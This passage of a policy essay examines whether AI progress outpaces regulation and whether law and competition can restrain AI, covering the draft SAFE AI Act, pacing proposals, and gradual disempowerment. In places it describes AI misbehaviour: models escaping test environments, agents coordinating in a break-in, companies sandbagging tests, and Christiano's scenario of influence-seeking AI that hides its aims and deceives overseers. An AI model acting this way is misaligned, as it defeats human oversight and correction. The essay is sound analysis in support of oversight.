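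The bill that Jacobs and her colleagues outlined, the SAFE AI Act, was a discussion draft by early December 2026 and one of three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of the three and the first to deal directly with the pace of progress. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to order an emergency halt almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

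METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November. At that rate, it would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work for a skilled person. The table applies the same doubling time to other delays.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide: 9 months from first sale to new law | 2.5 | About 6 times |
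| Draft SAFE AI Act: 18 months before most measures start | 5 | 32 times |
| The same, if Congress took a year to pass it | 8.3 | About 320 times |
| Thalidomide: 5 years from first sale to new law | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The last row implies a single task that would take one person more than a thousand years, which nobody could measure, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But the earlier rows don't depend on the exact doubling time. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead, it would still grow about 23-fold in 18 months.

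These figures measure capability and can't be converted directly into harm. The harm from AI also depends on how many people use it, what they let it control, how often it fails, and how well others are protected, just as steamboat deaths depended on how far people travelled as well as on the boilers. A model that can do programming tasks 32 times as long won't necessarily do 32 times as much damage, and might do no more than before.

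A small improvement in AI could also greatly increase the harm it can do. Some harmful projects have one difficult step, and AI may contribute almost nothing to them until it can do that step. A model that succeeds only half the time, which is METR's standard, would be too unreliable to run a power station but good enough for a criminal who can attack a thousand companies and needs only a few attacks to succeed.

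Slow adoption in risky settings, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, could protect people while capability rises. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of how American critical infrastructure works, and that its adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If so, the delay in regulation matters even if most offices and hospitals are slow to change, because the rest of the country depends on this infrastructure.

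Not every correction has to wait for a statute, though. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given the leading developers until 31 December, about four weeks, to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise what the administration already does by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A government can evidently act within one doubling of the time horizon when officials have the authority and know what they want. Creating new powers and building an institution able to use them takes longer.

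### Can AI speed up adaptation as well?

The comparison assumes that AI gets faster while people respond at their usual speed. If AI helped legislators, regulators and safety researchers as much as it helped AI developers, the 18 months might shrink too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger comes from unequal acceleration, which has the same effect as slowing down everything that can't keep up.

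"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster progress leaves less time for decisions by squeezing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and about 200 days later someone tests an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. For the people involved, the compressed century would be like living through the normal one while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

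MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to progress fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and more slowly where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Institutions also have their own timetables. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their final COVID vaccine trial, nearly a month passed before the FDA held a key meeting about authorising the vaccine. The agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Elected officials serve for years at a time, treaties can take years to negotiate, and people need years to become experts.

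Chan and colleagues apply this to computer security and biology. In computer security, AI could find and repair flaws as quickly as it exploits them, so defence might keep up with attack. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person.

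| Part of adaptation | How much AI could speed it up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | A great deal | Getting everyone to install the repair |
| Analysing evidence and drafting rules | A great deal, if officials can use it | Getting permission to use AI on sensitive material |
| Protecting people from a new disease | The design work | Trials, manufacturing and distribution |
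| Passing laws and agreeing treaties | Some of the preparation | Notice periods, elections and bargaining |

Governments could remove the obstacle in the second row. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants who work in sensitive areas can't easily use the best publicly available AI models. They suggest changing the purchasing and secrecy rules now and training staff before they need the skills. If progress were fast enough, getting good AI advice even a few months earlier could be very valuable.

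Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also treat the speed of adaptation as something people can change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, optimists say AI will cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have identified the right bottleneck but should also ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

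The same article calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience, in Wildavsky's sense, means coping with harms as they appear, but much of it has to be in place beforehand. For example, a factory that can make vaccines in an emergency has to be built before the epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when some users are malicious. They recommend starting now, even though they are among the people most inclined to expect slow social change.

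MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Hanson that some problems can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding promising drugs, extra money spent searching by hand today will make little difference. They would leave most work on nanotechnology until later for a similar reason. A problem needs early work if it will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the chance to deal with it will disappear.

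One of their examples is an agreement between the United States and China to share power and resources, whichever country develops superhuman AI first. Both could gain by agreeing in advance, because a country might value a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources more than a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to sign. More knowledge would therefore make such an agreement harder to reach, which is the opposite of what Hanson's argument assumes.

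### When is early work worth its cost?

The choice comes down to a comparison. Early work on a danger is worthwhile if

*p × L × s > C*

where *p* is the chance that progress is too fast for late correction, *L* is the expected loss if it is, *s* is the share of that loss that only early work can avert, and *C* is the cost of the work. The share *s* leaves out anything that people could do just as well later.

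These made-up numbers show how the rule works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of fast progress, that it would cause an expected loss of $10 trillion, and that early work could avert 2 percent of that loss. The expected benefit of the work is 0.10 × $10 trillion × 0.02, or $20 billion, so a $5 billion programme would be well worth funding. If the chance of fast progress were only 1 percent, the benefit would be $2 billion and the programme would cost more than it was worth. The break-even chance is 2.5 percent, so someone who thinks fast progress is very unlikely could still favour the programme.

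Hanson and his critics disagree about every term, though they don't always say which one they are arguing about.

| Term | Hanson | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast progress, *p* | Low for foom; much higher, in the coming centuries, for an economy that doubles in months | Substantial within a decade or two |
| Loss, *L* | Limited, as long as each AI venture is a small part of the world | Possibly human extinction |
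| Share only early work can avert, *s* | Tiny, because nobody can study systems that don't exist yet | Large enough to matter, because institutions and treaties take years |
| Cost, *C* | Includes the better-informed work that the same money could buy later | Small compared with the loss |

The first row often causes confusion because the rule requires the chance of any progress too fast to correct, not just the chance of foom. Hanson can still put *L* low if he thinks many competing systems would keep one another in check, but that is a different argument and requires different evidence.

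People also disagree about how to estimate *p*. Hanson extrapolates from earlier changes in the growth of the world economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions when that method is legitimate. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would calculate the effects of the explosion, and the usual length of economic eras would be irrelevant. One commenter replied that the essay offered no other basis for estimating rates and only appealed to uncertainty. That was a fair complaint when people had little but theory to go on. Since then, METR and others have measured how fast AI is improving. Their measurements are of little use for predicting the distant future but quite useful for predicting the next year or two, which is the period that matters for an 18-month delay.

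The critic concedes a good deal about *s*. He accepts Hanson's comparison with people in 1500, though only as far as it concerns the difficulty of control, and he agrees that present knowledge of how to control AI seems very inadequate. This helps Hanson, because even an enormous loss doesn't justify work that can't reduce it. But Hanson also wrote that efforts at control are most effective when they draw on "actual experience with concrete fielded systems". Such systems could do little in 2017, but by 2026 researchers had models that could work for hours without help and sometimes broke out of their test environments. By Hanson's own standard, safety work has become much more useful than it was when he advised people to wait.

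His complaint about Pascal's wager is harder to dismiss. If *L* is large enough, any chance, however tiny, seems to justify any sacrifice. The critic answers that the usual estimates aren't tiny, citing a survey in which over a third of people in the field put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent or more. That answers the complaint about *p*, but it doesn't show that a particular precaution would work, and precautions can also cause disasters. If a badly designed rule had even a small chance of putting dangerous AI in the hands of one government or company, the same enormous *L* would count against the rule. Large stakes make a precaution worth investigating carefully, but they don't show whether it would do more good than harm.

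### Rules that depend on speed

A government can reduce the cost of being wrong by preparing a rule now that applies only if progress turns out to be fast. Suppose a limit on the growth of AI capabilities would avert the same 2 percent of the loss as in the example, but would cost $100 billion in delayed benefits. Imposing it today would cost five times the expected benefit of $20 billion. Imposing it only if progress became fast, which has a probability of 10 percent, would cost $10 billion on average. Monitoring would add $0.5 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion, which is less than the expected benefit and makes the limit worthwhile.

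That assumes the monitors are never wrong. If they raise a false alarm one time in ten when progress is slow, the expected cost rises by $9 billion to $19.5 billion. Almost all the advantage is then gone, so the value of a rule based on speed depends on how accurately speed is measured.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. One proposed measure would limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They acknowledge that such powers could delay useful progress and be abused. For example, a government could use a poorly written rule to slow every company except one it favoured, which would concentrate power in that company.

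The draft SAFE AI Act contains a version of this limit. It would let CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

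Limiting growth in capabilities avoids a difficult problem of definition. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. It might or might not cover an engineer who uses an AI tool to improve a training program, or an AI that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, finds it more practical to require companies to test internal models before using them to build successors, but he asks who would decide whether a model had passed. With a limit on growth, a regulator would need to know only how much progress a company had made, not how it had made it.

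The speed-up is also hard to measure. METR analysed Anthropic's benchmark scores in different ways and got speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the law had capped the speed-up at 1.5 times, Anthropic and the regulator could have used different, defensible analyses and disagreed about whether the company had broken the limit. A company could also deliberately underperform on the official tests. Limits on inputs, such as compute, would be easier to check, but a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. A workable rule would probably need several measures, as well as access to unreleased models and the company's records.

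Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, which applies if the company either observes AI accelerating progress or expects it to. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

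It is sensible to include expected acceleration, because a company that waits for clear evidence of fast progress may have little time left to respond. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a measurement, and the company making the forecast is also affected by the result. Here Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, although it could have waited for more evidence. METR thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If that was right, the announcement came several months after the crossing, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double. A legal threshold would need someone outside the company to judge whether it had been met, and to do so faster.

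Others in the industry have asked for the means to slow down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean influencing when AI above a specified level of capability is developed, in a given country or worldwide. They put together a list of possible rules in about a week and describe none of them as finished. That is some evidence for starting early, since a government that needed such a rule at short notice would have only drafts to choose from.

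In January, Dario Amodei asked for limited rules unless stronger evidence of danger appeared, but by the autumn he was calling for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs one of the companies that such rules would bind, and rules that slowed his competitors could also help him. But someone who followed the decision rule, and whose estimate of *p* had risen during the year, would have made the same change.

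In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 raised the concern that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. But they disagreed about *red lines*, fixed limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them.

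Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. The more precisely a regulator defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. A ban on models with a time horizon above 100 hours would be clear, for instance, but a model could pass that mark and be harmless, or cause a disaster below it. One company researcher thought verifying compliance would be a nightmare. Another researcher said that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would not help when needed. A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everybody can see what they are.

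These interviews took place more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers now think. But the practical objections raised in them still apply. Several of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. Almost everyone interviewed favoured such measures, including people who disagreed about red lines.

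Reporting would make rules that depend on the speed of progress more accurate, though it doesn't slow progress itself. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what they must measure. In the made-up example, halving the rate of false alarms would save $4.5 billion on average, nine times what the monitoring costs.

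## Do law and competition suffice if no AI system pulls far ahead?

Hanson's case for waiting depends partly on his belief that society already controls organisations far cleverer than any person. A large company can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, and an army can overpower any citizen. He wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2022 that people don't seem much worse off for having let such organisations take over many roles. If AI comes from many suppliers of similar strength, as he forecast, he sees no reason why the methods that restrain organisations shouldn't restrain AI systems too.

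### How society restrains powerful organisations

The methods Hanson has in mind are law, competition, social norms and politics. Customers leave a firm that cheats them, and its victims can sue. People it never harmed may refuse to deal with it, and other organisations can unite against it politically. Nobody has to approve the firm's decisions beforehand or know what its managers really want.

Hanson expects AI systems to help and harm people mainly through the roles they take over, such as employer, supplier or soldier. A landlord, human or AI, can't take much advantage of a tenant who can move. A clever AI would also have clever AI competitors, and people would have their own AI advisers. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson applied this to propaganda. Teams of advertisers and game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, he argued, and people cope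 by listening to competing persuaders and trusting some of them to advise about the rest.

### A taxi firm loses control of its AI

Hanson imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. Suppose the AI stops sending cars to the people who ordered them. Passengers complain within the hour and call another taxi company, takings fall, and the firm replaces the AI with a rival product. The firm bears most of the cost, so it has good reason to test the AI before relying on it.

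If an AI runs the whole firm and stops obeying the investors, they can cut off its outside supplies, though it may do a lot of damage before those run out. Hanson compares this to a coup, in which managers ignore their shareholders or an army ignores its government. He thinks the usual defences against coups are good enough, and that one owner's loss of control is no great threat to other owners. A runaway car, plane or nuclear power plant is more dangerous to bystanders. For those cases he relies on liability, with enough insurance to cover the victims' losses, and in 2023 he suggested that the law might have to require the insurance.

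Compulsory insurance would have helped victims of steamboat accidents when the boats' owners couldn't pay. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect AI systems, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected boilers.

The taxi firm recovers because it can buy another AI of similar ability, and people can trace the missed pick-ups to the scheduler and estimate their cost. It also relies on people to check the AI. Passengers complain, managers stop using it, and judges hear any claims. Hanson's account holds only if all of this stays true as AI spreads.

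Insurance illustrates why it matters whether AI systems fail separately. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 taxi firms, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year, and a reserve of $200 million would run short less than once in 500 years. If all the firms use the same AI and it fails everywhere at once, the average yearly cost is the same, but one year in a hundred brings claims of $10 billion. The insurer then goes bankrupt and most victims get nothing. Having several AI suppliers doesn't prevent this, because all the firms could still choose the same one.

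### Failures that need no leading system

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described two ways that widely used AI could go wrong. He thought faster progress would make both worse, but wrote, "I'm scared even if we have several years."

One is that trial and error works well for goals that someone can score quickly, but less well for what people actually want, and AI will let people try vastly more strategies for reaching the goals they can score. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and both look the same in the statistics. Similarly, if the firm judges the taxi scheduler by average waiting time, the scheduler might learn to turn down bookings from distant suburbs. Its figures would improve, so the firm would have no obvious reason to replace it, and competing schedulers that did the same would look just as good.

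People can correct a bad measure once they notice it, and Christiano expects them to do so for a while. But as the systems get more complicated, finding the faults becomes too hard for people, and they need help from AI that developers have trained on some other measure. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their AI advisers mislead them about what the companies do. Because people really would be getting richer, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

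The other danger is AI that seeks influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that sought influence would have a reason to score well, since that is how it would get deployed. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He found some reassurance in developers improving AI in small steps, because early attempts at gaining influence might be too clumsy to survive training. But if these systems did spread, they would have good reason to be useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many of them failing together. That point might come during a war or a cyberattack, when a few systems failed and the disruption put others in situations their training hadn't covered, causing them to fail too.

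Christiano also noted that if people stop each small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a proper solution. Steamboat explosions came in all sizes, and even a weak law passed only after the loss of the *Moselle*.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said that dismissing AI systems might stop working once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI systems could prevent them from reversing the change. A taxi firm can replace one scheduler, but a society can't replace all its AI workers at once unless it has kept people who can do the work.

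The cryptographer Wei Dai answered Hanson more directly. Hanson had written that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Dai gave four others:

- People's property rights probably won't hold up if AI systems are far more capable than they are, even if no single system is in front.
- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, adds to the cost of building and running it. If the first human-level AI systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up.
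- AI systems will control a growing share of the economy. This may be slow by their standards and quick by ours.
- Far superhuman AI could change people's beliefs through propaganda, cults or clever philosophy. Even with secure property, Dai wrote, "I don't know how I would secure my mind."

Hanson answers the worry about property by asking why working adults don't kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks fear restrains them more than altruism does. They fear punishment and disapproval, and they also fear that one successful grab would make it easier for someone to do the same to them. Some of this carries over to AI systems, which would have reason to fear one another. But workers also expect to retire one day, which gives them a reason to protect retirees that AI systems would lack.

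In reply to Dai's second point, a commenter argued that developers will build in control anyway, because an AI nobody can control is useless. That is true of control that customers can check, for example by seeing whether the taxis arrive. But customers have less reason to pay for safeguards against a coordinated failure years later, which would mostly harm other people.

Dai's third point doesn't require theft or other bad behaviour. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest it at 20 percent a year, while people's wealth grows at 10 percent. After 53 years each side owns half, and after another 53 years people own 1 percent. People would be about 150 times as rich after the first 53 years, so they could be very comfortable while losing control of the economy. If everything happened ten times as fast, AI systems would own half of all wealth in just over five years.

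Hanson accepts that something like this could happen if AI systems are more patient or productive than people, or better protected from theft. He says humans might then live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation. Many of his critics find that unacceptable. Hanson is less troubled, provided the AI systems earn their position under the same rules people follow now. This part of the disagreement is about whether human control is valuable in itself, so more evidence wouldn't settle it.

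### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, using the economics of agency, which studies cases where one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) for help. An agent who knows things the principal doesn't may be able to collect extra pay, called an *agency rent*, or do less of what the principal wants.

Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent's work is worth 100 and the principal loses 10 of that, the principal keeps 90. If a cleverer agent produces 1,000 and the principal loses the same proportion, the principal keeps 900. The principal would be worse off than before only if the cleverer agent kept more than 910, or 91 percent. Hanson said he knew of nothing in the research literature to suggest that cleverness has such an effect. He pointed out that economists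 usually assume perfectly rational agents, and their models still give modest rents. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better by choosing stupid ministers.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent bad for its principal. But the usual models assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. Such a principal would refuse to hire an agent who left her worse off, so the models rule out the outcome that Christiano fears. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that this research rarely considers agents more intelligent than their principals. Hanson replied to critics that models with less rational principals exist and don't show huge rents. He reasonably asked anyone who disagreed to produce one that does.

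The young monarch also has neighbours. Another commenter pointed out that if the king next door gets much cleverer ministers, the child has to let her own ministers decide more and more, because competition between the kingdoms has become too complicated for her to follow. Each minister may be an excellent agent, and she still loses influence. (She will also grow up, and her ministers know it. Humanity may not catch up with its advisers.)

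Hanson himself says that agency gets harder when principals and rival agents can't see what an agent knows and does, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. AI could reduce some of these problems. An employer can run the same AI through thousands of test cases and record everything it does, which is impossible with a human manager. But an AI may also work too fast, or in too complicated a way, for people to follow. Copies of one model may coordinate easily, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. So even if cleverness does no harm by itself, these conditions could still make a cleverer AI a worse agent.

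### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without people. AI could weaken both people's control over institutions and the institutions' dependence on people.

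Firms replace workers with AI as it becomes better or cheaper, and a firm that refuses loses business to those that don't. People then receive a smaller share of income, so firms have less reason to make what people want. AI systems also take over decisions about investment and production, because a company that waits for human approval falls behind.

In culture, AI systems produce more and more of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape people's beliefs. A culture that left its members unable to support themselves used to die out or change. Davidson, who thinks this is a great point, writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but won't have to once AI does the work.

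Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives the public some power even between elections. A government that raised its money from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need much less of this cooperation. It might run efficiently and still hold elections, but officials who ignored the results would have less to fear.

These losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that shape opinion, and the resulting laws can make it easier to replace more people with AI. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss of influence could become irreversible. This can happen even if no AI rebels and no developer is ahead, because a major cause is competition, which Hanson relies on to protect people.

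His comparison with firms and armies is also weakest here. The superhuman organisations that society has learned to control all consist of people. An accountant can report a fraud, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An organisation of AI systems would have such safeguards only if someone built them in, and law and politics have little experience of restraining one.

The economist Tyler Cowen called gradual disempowerment one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) he asked when humans were ever in control. Nobody chose the invention of farming or the Industrial Revolution, but most institutions have still depended on people, and people can lose that role even if they never steered history.

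Davidson asks why people with trustworthy AI advisers would let themselves lose power, since an adviser could warn them at each step. A warning might not be enough, because an honest adviser could correctly tell a company that it would go bankrupt if it kept its human managers while its rivals replaced theirs. The companies would need an agreement that binds all of them. AI advisers could help negotiate one, but it would only work if people could enforce it, so Davidson's objection is strongest early on, while they still have that power.

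Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society drifting towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas real people organise, strike and vote for someone else. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval before the AI exists.

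He is right that resistance belongs in the forecast. The bills in Congress and the AI employees' letter on pacing are early signs of it. But resistance works partly because others need the people who resist. A strike costs an employer nothing if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Christiano also thought some countries might slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. So early resistance makes gradual disempowerment less likely, but resistance weakens as AI replaces more people.

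### Is it only fear of change?

Hanson also replies that people have always feared that the future would have different values. On Overcoming Bias, he compared fears of AI with older fears about immigration, rebellious young people, genetic engineering and gay marriage. He wrote that the worry that change will make society lose its current values is "much more about change in general than about AI in particular", so anyone who holds it should try to slow change of every kind.

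This is fair to people who only say that AI will speed up the drift of values, but it applies less well to the argument from replacement. Immigrants and young people may change a country's values, but they still need food, work and safety, and the country's institutions still depend on them. If AI systems ran those institutions and did the work, the institutions could do well even if people did badly. Slowing change in general wouldn't fix that, because a society could replace its people with AI systems over sixty years and end up in the same position.

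Hanson has since come to fear change in general himself. *Our Big Oops* argues that modern cultures are drifting into habits that don't help them survive, and that correcting this seems to require drastic changes to how cultures evolve. Hanson was still writing mainly about cultural drift in October 2026, and one of his September posts is titled "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". If he is right, describing a danger as "change in general" doesn't make it less worrying. AI would also remove one of the remaining sources of feedback, the need for a culture to keep its members productive.

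### From speed to replacement

The case for an AI exception set out at the start depended on AI improving faster than society adapts. Gradual disempowerment is a different reason to treat AI as an exception. Craftsmen, inspectors, insurers, voters and victims made earlier inventions safe, and those inventions didn't take over their roles. A steam engine replaced muscle, but it couldn't serve on a jury or inspect boilers. AI may be exceptional because it could take over the work of correcting AI, along with the jobs that give people a say in how society corrects any problem. This reason could hold even if AI systems never designed their successors.

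For this to happen, AI would have to replace people almost completely in the roles that give them power. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, that tenth would become scarce and probably well paid, and those doing it could still go on strike. Partial automation has rarely left a whole population without influence. Hanson noted in 2022 that greater automation of a job had, on average, no effect on its wages or number of workers over two decades. But those workers could move to jobs that weren't automated, so this is weaker evidence about AI that could do those jobs too.

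The two grounds call for different precautions.

| | If the danger is speed | If the danger is replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | How fast capabilities grow and how much AI research AI does | Which essential work people could still do, and who receives the income |
| What slowing AI achieves | Gives institutions time to catch up | Postpones the loss of influence, unless people use the time to protect it |
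| What more competition does | Keeps one developer from overtaking the rest | May push everyone to delegate more |
| Main precautions | Limits on capability growth, tests before each new generation | Human control over the use of force, wide ownership of AI, reserve capacity to run services without it |
| When to stop | When adaptation has caught up | Perhaps never |

Hanson has proposed a precaution that belongs in the right-hand column, although he offers it for a sudden transition. He divides the future economy into three groups: AI systems, the owners of AI and its inputs (such as hardware and land), and everyone else. Most people are now in the last group and would lose their living if AI abruptly took most jobs. He suggests "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out only in that case, from a worldwide portfolio of assets that gain from AI. It is cheap to hold while the event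 is unlikely, and it covers people in countries with no AI industry to tax. But it pays only if courts still enforce the contract against owners who have become far richer than the policyholders, so it protects people's income better than their power.

Reserve capacity would do more to preserve human power over AI systems. A hospital, electricity grid or tax office that can run for a month without AI can switch off a faulty system. Christiano thought that reducing dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive, and the cost would rise as skilled people retired and nobody trained replacements. Early on, reserve capacity might require little more than regular drills and some staff who still knew the old methods.

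A technology optimist could accept insurance and drills without giving up much. A ban on replacing workers would be far harder to accept, since replacing human labour is much of what made earlier inventions worth having. The argument from replacement supports such a ban only for jobs that are themselves a check on power, such as those of judges, soldiers and AI inspectors.
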